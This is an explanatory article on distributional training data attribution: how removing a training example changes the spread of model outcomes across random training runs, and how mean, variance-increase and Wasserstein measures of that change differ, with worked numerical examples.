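# Distributional influence of training examples: measuring how an example changes the whole spread of outcomes across training runs

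## How can a training example influence a model whose training is random?

Distributional influence measures how much one training example matters to a machine-learning model. It compares a group of models trained with the example to a group trained without it, and the difference between the groups is the example's influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea. The older definition of influence compares only one model trained with the example to one trained without it. Because training is random, two networks trained on exactly the same data come out different, so a difference between two models may have nothing to do with the example.

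### Examples, runs and measurements

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training uses examples to adjust them. In one standard exercise, each example pairs eight numbers describing a concrete mix with the strength of the resulting concrete. The network predicts the strength from the eight numbers, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the true strengths.

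A training program starts from random weights, picks a small batch of examples, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, makes those adjustments and repeats with another batch. The whole process, from the random start to the final weights, is one training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the concrete exercise for several of their experiments, with a network that is updated 580 times on batches of 32 mixes.

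A measurement is any number computed from the trained model, such as the strength it predicts for a new mix or, for a model that classifies photographs, its loss on one test photograph. It can describe the model's general behaviour, like the average loss over a large test set, but people who study the effect of training data often focus on a single test input because they want to know where one particular answer came from.

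The leave-one-out question is what the measurement would have been if one particular example had not been in the training data. The answer can help people fix a model's mistakes. For example, if a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the cause may be a few mislabelled huskies in the training set, which people can delete once they find them. The direct way to answer the question, also called leave-one-out, is to remove the example, retrain from scratch and measure again.

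The classical definition of influence follows from it. Write $D$ for the dataset, $z$ for the example, $\theta^*(D)$ for the weights that come out of training on $D$, and $m$ for the measurement. Then

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z)),$$

which is the measurement with the example minus the measurement without it. If the loss on a test photograph is 0.50 with the example and 0.53 without, the influence is −0.03, and the example was helping. Some authors subtract the other way round, among them Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, so anyone comparing numbers across papers should check the sign first.

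Retraining once for every example in a set of 50,000 usually takes far too much compute, so researchers use attribution methods, which estimate the effect of removing training data without retraining. Influence functions make this estimate from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights, while unrolled differentiation traces an example's effect through every update of a training run.

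There is a catch in the notation. Writing $\theta^*(D)$ treats the trained weights as a function of the dataset, so that the same data always give the same model. For some models this is true. Anyone who fits a straight line to a cloud of points by least squares gets the one best line, wherever the search for it began. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and the one where a run ends up depends on where it started and which route it took. Researchers in the field know this perfectly well. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, an influential paper on attribution, say in a footnote that the randomness of training often makes a model's output a random variable, and that they will write it as deterministic to keep the notation simple. (They come back to the randomness later in the paper.)

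### How much chance moves a model

Almost every training run starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, which determines which examples share a batch and which come early or late. Many training programs add more randomness, for instance by switching off random parts of the network at each step or by randomly flipping and shifting images. The computer generates all these choices from a starting number called the seed, so changing the seed changes the starting weights and the data order, and therefore produces a different model.

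Suppose someone trains a classifier five times on the same data, using a different random seed each time, and the loss on one test photograph comes out as 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.52. The mean is 0.50. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.0002. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.014, which is roughly how far a typical run lands from the mean. The distribution describes which values occur and how often. Five runs give only a rough estimate of it, while thousands would give a smooth curve. Many differently shaped curves have the same mean and variance.

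*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the final loss varied between training runs of a language model with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. Over five runs, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. That is less than a quarter of one per cent of the loss itself, which was around 3.6, going by the curve the paper fitted across model sizes.

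That figure is an average over a test set of four million tokens, and averaging over so much text hides most of the differences between the models. Narrower measurements can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that for larger models, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, accuracy on benchmark tests varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, which is a rescaled version of the average loss, was among the relatively stable results.

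Image generators also score differently from one training run to the next. They are usually scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better. A generator starts each picture from random noise, so even one fixed model gets a slightly different FID on each new set of pictures. Careful researchers score several sets and report an error bar. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) compared that error bar with the effect of retraining the model. They trained 25 copies of one generator, differing only in their random seeds, and scored each copy on ten sets of pictures. Generating new pictures moved the score by a standard deviation of 0.137, while retraining moved it by 0.438, or 3.2 times as much, around a mean of 34.74. They say half a point of FID is enough to reorder a leaderboard.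 Larger models did not remove the spread between training runs, which stayed at roughly one to two per cent of the score across the four sizes they tried.

Both teams also varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What differed between runs | Language model, standard deviation of final loss (Kim and colleagues) | Image generator, standard deviation of FID (Dufour and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
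| All random choices | 0.0082 | 0.438 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 0.221 |
| Noise in the training loss only | – | 0.336 |
| Nothing (same seed) | – | 0.047 |

A standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be off by a third, so the order of the three language-model figures means little. A single source of randomness is enough to produce most of the spread. If starting weights and data order acted independently, their variances would add, and the language model's first row would be about 0.0105, but it is lower. The image generator's combined variance is also less than the sum of the variances from its separate sources. A plausible explanation is that any difference between two runs makes them diverge, and a second difference adds little to the divergence.

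The last row is a control in which the seed was fixed, so the runs differed only through tiny rounding differences between graphics processors. These made the weights of the finished models differ by about five or six per cent, but the score hardly changed. The spread in the first row therefore comes from the random choices.

### Telling the example from chance

If we remove one picture from the invented classifier's training data and train five more times, the losses on the test photograph might be 0.40, 0.62, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.43. Someone who trained only once with the picture and once without it would see just one loss from each list. If the loss was 0.49 with the picture and 0.62 without it, the classical formula would give −0.13 and the picture would look valuable. If the loss without it was 0.40 instead, the formula would give +0.09 and the picture would look harmful. Two runs from the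 first list, both trained on the full data, can also differ by 0.04.

Real networks behave like this too. Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs, using ten seeds, and examined the effect of every training image on every test image. The noise was often larger than the influence, and training images rarely had an effect on a test image that could be clearly distinguished from the noise. These datasets are tiny, so each image is a noticeable share of the training data. One image in a set of 50,000 would normally have much less influence.

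Influence estimates from attribution methods also vary between training runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. An image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (November 2026), Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse drew 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs, and trained a network on each half 40 times with different seeds. For each of 2,000 test images, they divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to which half the network had seen. The median ratio was 3.43, so for a typical test image the seed mattered more than the choice of half. If the effects of single photographs add up, that ratio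 implies that removing a typical one shifts the mean result across seeds by about a two-hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds.

Chance does not always outweigh an example's influence by so much. In the same paper, the ratio was 0.19 for a language model that learned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for one trained further on Wikipedia text. Both language models started from already-trained weights, whereas the photograph classifiers started from scratch each time. That probably explains a good part of the gap, though the tasks and models differ in other ways too.

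A change that appears after one retraining may come from the missing example or from the seed, and comparing two runs cannot show which. The usual remedy is to train several times with the example and several times without it, then subtract the means. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls the result the expected leave-one-out effect and notes that, for a single example, the noise of retraining often swamps it. Averaging out that noise can take many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, with 50 seeds, to check the effect of removing 50 examples from the training data of a small language model. With enough runs, the chance part of the difference shrinks towards zero, and any remaining shift in the mean is due to the example.

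But comparing means can miss a change in the spread of outcomes. Both invented lists of losses average exactly 0.50, so by this method the missing picture had no influence, even though removing it raised the standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.086. Every run gave nearly the same loss on the test photograph when the picture was in the data, but the loss varied much more between runs when it was left out.

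Two training examples can have the same average effect on a model and still call for different decisions. Panda and colleagues imagine two examples that both look harmful. Deleting the first raises the model's accuracy by 0.1 per cent in every run. Deleting the second raises it by 1 per cent in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest, so the average gain is the same. A developer who can retrain only once should delete the first, because deleting the second will most likely achieve nothing, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should delete the second.

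## How is influence defined as a difference between two distributions?

The classical formula subtracts one measurement from another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues put a whole distribution on each side instead. Their Definition 1 is one line long:

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\left(m_{\#}\mu_{D} \,\|\, m_{\#}\mu_{D \setminus z}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $z$ the example and $m$ the measurement, as before. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

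### The symbols

$\mu_D$ is the distribution of trained weights for the dataset $D$. Training is random, so the finished weights $\theta^*(D)$ are too. For any set $A$ of possible weights,

$$\mu_D(A) = \mathbb{P}[\theta^*(D) \in A],$$

which is the probability that a training run ends somewhere in $A$. Nobody can write this distribution down for a real neural network, but anyone with enough computing power can draw samples from it, because each new training run is one sample.

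The measurement distribution $m_{\#}\mu_D$ follows from $\mu_D$. The # sign means that $m$ turns a distribution over weights into a distribution over measurements. For example, the probability of a loss below 0.50 is the total probability of all the weights that give such a loss. The invented classifier's five losses are a small sample from such a distribution.

Comparing measurements is more practical than comparing weights. The network in the concrete exercise has about 34,000 weights. We can learn very little from fifty runs about a distribution over 34,000 numbers, but we can get a usable estimate of the distribution of one predicted strength. Comparing weights can also be misleading, because renumbering the units inside a network makes its weights look quite different without changing its answers.

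$\mu_{D \setminus z}$ and $m_{\#}\mu_{D \setminus z}$ are the corresponding distributions for the dataset without the example. The difference function $\Delta$ turns the two measurement distributions into one number. The double bar only separates them, with the full dataset's distribution on the left.

The formula doesn't pair individual runs, so the true influence is the same whether or not run 7 with the example and run 7 without it share a seed. If training had no randomness, each distribution would shrink to a single value, and subtracting their means would give the classical formula.

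### Three difference functions and their signs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not fix a single $\Delta$ but name three possible choices. Here $X$ is the measurement with the example in the data, and $Y$ is the measurement without it. The last column shows the result of each choice for the invented losses, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 with the picture and from 0.40 to 0.62 without it.

| Name | Formula | Meaning of a positive value | Invented losses |
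|---|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$ | The example raises the average measurement | 0 |
| Variance-increase influence | $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$ | Removing the example makes runs differ more | 0.0071 |
| Wasserstein influence | $\mathcal{W}_2(X, Y)$ | The two distributions differ | 0.072 |

The first two formulas subtract in opposite orders. Mean influence is the mean with the example minus the mean without it. Variance-increase influence is the variance without the example minus the variance with it, because it measures how much removing the example increases the variance. Using the same order for both would give one of them the wrong sign. The Wasserstein distance, the least root-mean-square movement that turns one distribution into the other, is never negative and is the same in either order.

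Whether a positive mean influence is good or bad depends on the quantity measured and the order of subtraction. A helpful example lowers a loss but raises the probability of the right answer. Like Nguyen and colleagues, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reverses the subtraction, taking the loss without the example minus the loss with it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses both orders, one for removing an example from the dataset and the other for removing it from a single training step.

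Mean influence is older than the general definition. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defined the influence of a training example as the probability, over the randomness of training, that a trained model gets a test input right, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. This is mean influence with a measurement that equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single probability describes the entire distribution of such a measurement, so the other difference functions add little.

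$\Delta$ can also be a change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training data by how much removing it raises the entropy of a prediction.

### Groups of examples

The definition extends to a group of examples by replacing $z$ with the group and removing all of it at once. In one demonstration, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the concrete mixes and compared 50 models trained on all the data with models trained on the remaining nine-tenths.

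A group's influence need not equal the sum of its members' influences. If a dataset contains two copies of the same photograph, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other, while removing both could matter a lot. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied a similar effect. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers, and measured how much including a record lowered the model's loss on that record. The average reduction was 1.41 for records without near-duplicates and 0.50 for records with them.

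Attribution methods usually estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual examples. Park and colleagues call this linearity a "latent assumption" of many popular methods. It may be a fair approximation for mean influence, but adding Wasserstein influences has a further problem because they ignore direction. If one example raises the loss by 0.02 in every run and another lowers it by 0.02, each has a Wasserstein influence of 0.02. If their effects add, removing both leaves the loss unchanged, so the pair's influence is 0, not the 0.04 obtained by summing their Wasserstein influences.

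### Choosing the measurement

An influence value means little unless the user specifies the measurement $m$. Even three measurements of the same prediction can produce different rankings of training examples by influence.

Take a test photograph to which the classifier gives the right label with probability 0.90 in every run. Without training picture A, the probability is 0.80 in every run. Without picture B, it stays at 0.90 in nine runs out of ten and falls to 0.01 in the tenth. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label, and the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The mean influences are then:

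| Measurement | Picture A | Picture B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.100 | 0.089 | A |
| Loss | −0.118 | −0.450 | B |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.68 | A |

The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so one terrible run in ten dominates the average loss. Log-odds also give that run a large weight, but they stretch the scale near 1 as well, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 counts for much more than it does in the loss. The three measurements can rank training pictures differently, from most helpful to most harmful, because each is averaged over runs. With a single run on each side, they would all give the same ranking, since each measurement either always rises or always falls as the probability increases.

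Researchers often choose a measurement because it is easy to predict. Park and colleagues use log-odds for classifiers partly because adding up the effects of single examples predicts log-odds well, both in theory and in experiments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the absolute error for regression, negative log-odds for most classifiers and the training loss for a language model, and notes that some choices work better than others. A user who cares about rare but severe failures might still prefer the loss, even if it is harder to predict.

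The same choice between loss and log-odds also matters inside an attribution method. The gradient of the loss is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the word. When the model is 99 per cent sure of a word, the loss gradient is therefore a hundred times smaller than the log-odds gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained language models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one of their cases, a method using the loss gradient ranked a correct document 582nd out of 1,000. With log-odds gradients, the document ranked first. The model and its training data were the same both times, so only the estimate of the document's influence had changed.

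### Choosing what varies

The distributions also depend on which random choices the user lets vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the starting weights and the selection of batches as random. People who adapt an existing language model normally start every run from the same trained weights, as Yu and colleagues do, so their runs show only how the adaptation varies, not the effect of retraining the original model. A user can also fix every random choice and study influence on one particular model, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) set out to do in *MAGIC*.

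The data order matters too, as Panda and colleagues showed with two swapped images. Wang and colleagues estimated influence throughout the training of a language model with 410 million weights. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch in the middle, and rose again towards the end. If every run shuffles the data, the measurement distribution mixes all these positions. The example's influence may be quite different if the developers always use a planned order, because the example then keeps its place.

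Some researchers let the rest of the dataset vary too, mainly to save computing power. Feldman and Zhang calculated that measuring every example in a set of 50,000 directly, even with a standard error of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. So they trained 4,000 networks on random 70 per cent samples of a photograph collection and, for each example, compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not, which let them use every network to measure every example. This method estimates an example's average influence over many possible datasets rather than its influence within the full one. That may be an acceptable substitute for mean influence, but a variance from such runs would be harder to interpret because it includes differences between samples as well as between seeds.

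### Fixing the training recipe

Everything else about training has to stay the same with and without the example, but it isn't always obvious what "the same" means once an example is removed.

The concrete network gets 580 updates. If someone removes a tenth of the mixes and keeps the number of passes through the data constant, the network gets only about 522, so any change in the measurement comes partly from shorter training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep all 580 updates, so the model sees each remaining mix about 11 per cent more often. The difference is trivial for one example out of 50,000, but it might not be for large groups. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), which removes whole datasets from a language model's training, gives results both for training on everything that remains and for keeping the number of steps equal.

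There are also several ways to remove an example. One is to delete it from the dataset, in which case other examples move up to fill the batches. Ilyas and Engstrom leave it in its batch and multiply its loss by zero, so every other example keeps its place and the number of steps can't change. Wang and colleagues remove it from a single step, which removes it completely only if training uses each example once, as is often the case for large language models.

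A shortcut that takes less compute is to train the finished model a little more without the example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) uses this shortcut and reports that the resulting weights were close to those from training from scratch. However, $\mu_{D \setminus z}$ covers only models that were never trained on the example, which excludes models made this way.

The training recipe includes even details that look purely technical. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the make-up of the batches, the order of the data and the schedule of step sizes. If an attribution method gets these details wrong, its estimate describes a different training program from the one actually used. Matching the formula to the optimiser made the estimates significantly more accurate in all four of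 the paper's settings.

### When the learner collects its own data

Definition 1 assumes that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This assumption fails when a model's behaviour affects the data it receives later. For instance, a program that learns which advertisement to show only receives data on how people react to the ones it showed. Changing one early observation can change its later choices, and therefore its later data.

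Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions that are the same for a fixed dataset. One is how the outcome changes if we cancel what the learner learned from one observation and then replay the recorded data that followed. The other is how it changes if we cancel the same update but let the altered learner collect new data. Rege proves that the answers can have opposite signs, even for a learner that makes only two choices between two options. In Rege's explanation, the learner tries the worse option and gets no reward. On the recorded data, this looks like a harmful observation. But getting no reward pushed the learner towards the better option, so without that observation the learner would have explored less efficiently and ended up worse.

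More detailed replays don't solve the problem in general. Rege shows that two environments can give the same result for every possible replay and still differ in what happens when the learner collects new data. But the gap becomes small when each update is small and the learner keeps a reasonable chance of trying every option.

Distributional influence could still compare two sets of outcomes when data is collected during training, but each run would have to include that collection. "The dataset without $z$" would also need a new meaning, because each run produces its own dataset and some may never contain $z$. Rege therefore assigns influence to one observation at one moment in one run. The same issue affects language models, since developers now often train them further on their own answers.

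### Other uses of the word "distributional"

Meeus and colleagues also call influence distributional, but they mean a spread over training examples. They average over many models to get a single number for the influence of one record on another, then look at how all 1,500 influences on a given record are spread out. The largest influence was on average nine times the second largest for records without near-duplicates, but only 1.3 times for records with them. In Definition 1, the spread is over training runs, so it exists even for a single training example and a single test input.

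The phrase "distributional influence" appeared earlier in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), where it means the effect of an input or an internal unit on a network's output, averaged over a distribution of inputs such as all pictures of cats. That calculation uses one trained network and removes no training data.

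## What do the mean shift, the variance increase and the Wasserstein distance each capture and miss?

The three difference functions that Mlodozeniec and colleagues name can rank the same training examples differently. Four hypothetical removals of training data show why. A network predicts the strength of one new concrete mix in megapascals (MPa), and its error is the prediction minus the true strength. When the network trains on all the data, the error across runs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the network is right on average and a typical run is off by about 1 MPa.

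Removing example A moves the whole curve up by 0.5. Removing B moves it up by only 0.1 but doubles its width. Removing C makes every run either exactly 1 MPa too low or exactly 1 MPa too high, with equal chance. Removing D halves the width of the curve.

| Removed | Error without the example | Mean influence (MPa) | Variance-increase influence (MPa²) | Wasserstein influence (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
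| A | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 2 | −0.1 | 3 | 1.005 |
| C | −1 or +1, so mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.636 |
| D | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 |

Ignoring signs, mean influence ranks A first, then B, with C and D tied at zero. Variance ranks B first, then D, with A and C tied at zero. Wasserstein influence ranks B first, then C, with A and D tied. Someone who used only the mean and the variance would conclude that C has no effect, although removing it completely changes the pattern of outcomes.

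### The average outcome

Mean influence has the same units as the measurement, and its sign shows whether an example raises or lowers the average prediction. A's value of −0.5 means that having A in the data lowers the average prediction by 0.5 MPa. Here this helps, because without A the network would predict too high.

An example's mean influence on the average loss over a test set is exactly the average of its mean influences on the individual test inputs. The variance increase and the Wasserstein distance lack this property. The variance of an average loss, for instance, can't be calculated from the individual variances alone, because it also depends on whether the losses rise and fall together from run to run.

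The mean does not measure how widely the runs scatter. In the invented classifier example, the mean error after removing C is 0, but no run has an error of 0.

How much this matters depends on the measurement. Suppose we keep the mean as the difference function but measure the squared error instead of the error. The average squared error is the squared mean error plus the variance, so it is 1 with all the data, 1.25 without A, 4.01 without B, 1 without C and 0.25 without D. The mean influences are now −0.25, −3.01, 0 and 0.75. B is now by far the most helpful example, and D is harmful, although its mean influence on the error itself was zero.

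If a developer's costs rise in proportion to some quantity, the developer can measure that quantity and use mean influence, which already includes any effect of the spread on the average cost. Mean influence is not enough when the developer cares about something that an average of the chosen measurement can't show, such as whether two separately trained models will agree.

### Repeatability

A positive variance-increase influence means that including the example reduced the variance of the outcome across training runs. The influence is 4 − 1 = 3 for B and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for D. These values are in squared units, which are hard to picture. Removing B raises the standard deviation by 1 MPa, and removing D lowers it by 0.5 MPa.

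The variance increase is also asymmetric. Removing B doubles the standard deviation and removing D halves it, but B's value is four times as large as D's in absolute size. Removing an example can raise the variance without limit but can lower it by at most its original value, which is 1 here. Ranking examples by absolute size therefore favours those whose removal makes training less stable. To treat doubling and halving as equal changes, one can compare the ratio of the two standard deviations.

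A shift of the whole curve leaves the variance alone, which is why A scores zero. C scores zero too, because the two groups of runs happen to have the same variance as the original bell curve. But a developer who trains two models would notice the change. With all the data, their predictions differ by 2 MPa or more about 16 per cent of the time. Without C, it happens half the time. (The average squared difference between two runs is always twice the variance, so it is 2 both times.)

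Less variance isn't always an improvement, either. If the network's predictions were 3 MPa too high on average, removing D would halve their spread around the wrong value. About 2 per cent of runs would come within 1 MPa of the truth with D in the data, and practically none without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest looking for the examples whose addition or removal would reduce variance most, and so reduce the model's uncertainty. That seems reasonable for added examples. But if removing examples makes the runs agree more, the models may just have lost the evidence that made them disagree, so researchers should check accuracy before treating the lower variance as an improvement.

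### Matching sorted outcomes

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) traces the Wasserstein distance to the old problem of how best to move a pile of earth into a pit of a different shape.

When the measurement is a single number, the calculation is easy. Sort the outcomes with the example and the outcomes without it, match lowest with lowest and so on up to the highest, and take the root-mean-square gap. For the invented classifier's losses, the matching looks like this:

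| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the picture | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Loss without it | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The squared gaps average 0.00516, and the square root of that is 0.072.

Matching in order is always the cheapest way. Take two outcomes $x_1 < x_2$ from one list and $y_1 < y_2$ from the other. Crossing them over, so that the lower $x$ goes to the higher $y$, changes the total squared movement by

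$$(x_1-y_2)^2 + (x_2-y_1)^2 - (x_1-y_1)^2 - (x_2-y_2)^2 = 2(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1),$$

which is positive. Any matching with a crossing can therefore be improved by undoing it, until everything is in order. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, prove the equivalent result that sorting both lists gives the highest correlation that any pairing can have.

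For smooth distributions, or lists of different lengths, the same idea works with quantiles. Let $Q_X(t)$ be the value that a fraction $t$ of the runs with the example fall at or below, so that $Q_X(0.5)$ is the median, and let $Q_Y(t)$ be the same for runs without it. Then

$$\mathcal{W}_2^2(X,Y) = \int_0^1 \left(Q_X(t) - Q_Y(t)\right)^2 dt.$$

In example C, every outcome below the median moves to −1 and every outcome above it moves to +1. A run at 0.2 moves by 0.8, and a run at 2.5 moves by 1.5. The root-mean-square movement over the whole distribution is 0.636.

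The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which is its main advantage over the mean and the variance. It also depends on how far outcomes move. Rounding every prediction to the nearest hundredth of a megapascal would turn the smooth curve into a row of spikes, but the distance would be only about 0.003, because no outcome moves by more than 0.005. A divergence, which compares probabilities at each value, can be enormous for the same change.

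The definition doesn't pair runs by seed, so it can miss changes to individual models. Suppose removing an example flipped the sign of every run's error, so that a run 1.3 MPa too high became 1.3 MPa too low. The root-mean-square change across runs would be 2 MPa, but the bell curve would look the same and all three influences would be zero. Panaretos and Zemel point out that any pairing of the outcomes gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. The root-mean-square change between runs paired by seed is therefore at least as large as the Wasserstein influence and may be much larger.

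### Location, scale and shape

A single Wasserstein distance doesn't show what kind of change took place, but its square splits neatly into three parts. Write each quantile function as a mean plus a standard deviation times a standardised curve:

$$Q_X(t) = \bar{X} + \sigma_X u(t), \qquad Q_Y(t) = \bar{Y} + \sigma_Y v(t),$$

where $u$ and $v$ both have mean 0 and variance 1. Subtract one from the other, square the result and average over $t$. The products of a mean with $u$ or $v$ vanish, because $u$ and $v$ average to zero, which leaves

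$$\mathcal{W}_2^2 = (\bar{X}-\bar{Y})^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\sigma_X\sigma_Y\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the average of $u(t)v(t)$, the correlation of the two quantile functions. Rearranging the last three terms gives

$$\mathcal{W}_2^2 = (\bar{X}-\bar{Y})^2 + (\sigma_X-\sigma_Y)^2 + 2\sigma_X\sigma_Y(1-\rho).$$

Chen and colleagues call the three terms location, size and shape. Others use slightly different names; *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026), for example, calls the difference in means the "bias". According to *Multiple factor analysis of distributional data* (2018), $\rho$ equals 1 only if the two distributions have the same quantiles after each is standardised by its own mean and standard deviation. In other words, the shape term is zero if stretching and sliding one curve turns it into the other.

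| Removed | Location | Scale | Shape | Total | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.636 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For C, the standardised curve without the example is −1 below the median and +1 above it. The correlation $\rho$ is then the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so the shape term is $2(1-0.798)$.

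A and D have the same total for different reasons: removing A moves every outcome by 0.5 in the same direction, while removing D pulls the outcomes towards the middle. In the classifier example, where the means are equal, the scale term makes up about 99 per cent of the squared distance and shape makes up the rest.

The table also shows when the Wasserstein distance adds no information. Any normal curve can be shifted and stretched into any other, so if measurements are close to normal with and without the example, the distance depends only on the two means and the two standard deviations. The means and variances already contain that information, and changes in them have signs that show the direction of the effect. The distance adds information when removing the example changes the distribution's shape, for example by splitting the runs into groups or adding a long tail of bad ones.

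The Wasserstein distance can still work as a first filter when the curves are normal. None of the three terms is negative, so the distance is at least as large as the change in the mean or the change in the standard deviation, whichever is larger. An example with a Wasserstein influence of 0.01 MPa therefore cannot have shifted the mean by 0.3 MPa. An example with a small mean influence can still change the spread or the shape a lot.

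### Restoring the sign

A Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it can't show whether an example helped or harmed. Reporting the mean influence and the change in standard deviation next to the distance shows whether the mean and the spread each rose or fell.

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) describes a finer method. It works most cleanly for the 1-Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal{W}_1$, which averages the gaps between matched outcomes without squaring them. For every percentage, the method compares the central ranges of the two distributions, such as the middle 50 per cent or the middle 90 per cent. Any difference in width counts as dispersion. If one range is also higher or lower than the other, the remaining gap counts as a shift. Averaging over all the percentages gives four amounts that add up to the distance: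 shifted up, shifted down, more dispersed and less dispersed.

For A, the whole distance of 0.5 is a shift, and for D, the whole distance of 0.399 is dispersion. B's distance of 0.802 consists of 0.798 dispersion and 0.004 shift, although the means differ by 0.1. The shift is so small because most of the narrow curve's central ranges lie entirely within those of the wide curve without B. For C, the distance consists of a 0.369 decrease in dispersion and a 0.167 increase, because most runs in the bell curve are nearer to zero than ±1, but some are further out. These two effects cancel in the variance, which does not change.

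Resin and colleagues prove that, for distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching, their decomposition of $\mathcal{W}_1$ is the only one that meets a few natural conditions. One condition is that shifting a distribution should not change the dispersion amounts. Their decomposition of $\mathcal{W}_2$ violates this condition, so the location, scale and shape terms are probably easier to interpret for $\mathcal{W}_2$.

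### Average or root-mean-square movement

Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose $\mathcal{W}_2$ for their definition, but $\mathcal{W}_1$ would fit it equally well. Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, illustrates the choice between them with ages at death. Moving a death from age ten to age zero counts as 10 under $\mathcal{W}_1$ but as 100 under $\mathcal{W}_2$, which squares each distance and so gives long moves disproportionate weight. Sauerberg prefers $\mathcal{W}_1$ for lifespans because the result is simply a number of years. $\mathcal{W}_2$ is also in years after taking the square root, but it is a root-mean-square movement, which most people find harder to picture than an average.

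$\mathcal{W}_1$ and $\mathcal{W}_2$ differ most for rare, large changes. Suppose every run gives exactly 0 when the full dataset is used. Removing one example raises every run to 0.1. Removing another raises one run in 100 to 10 and leaves the rest at 0. $\mathcal{W}_1$, the average distance moved, is 0.1 for both removals, but $\mathcal{W}_2$ is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. In general, if a fraction $q$ of the runs moves by a distance $d$ and the rest don't move, $\mathcal{W}_1$ is $qd$ and $\mathcal{W}_2$ is $\sqrt{q}\,d$.

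Higher orders raise each movement to the third power or more before averaging. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, describe the order as a setting that adjusts sensitivity to outliers. A user who thinks one disastrous run in a hundred is much worse than a slight drift in all of them has a good reason to prefer $\mathcal{W}_2$ to $\mathcal{W}_1$. But a few extreme runs can then determine the result, so it may change a lot when somebody repeats the experiment.

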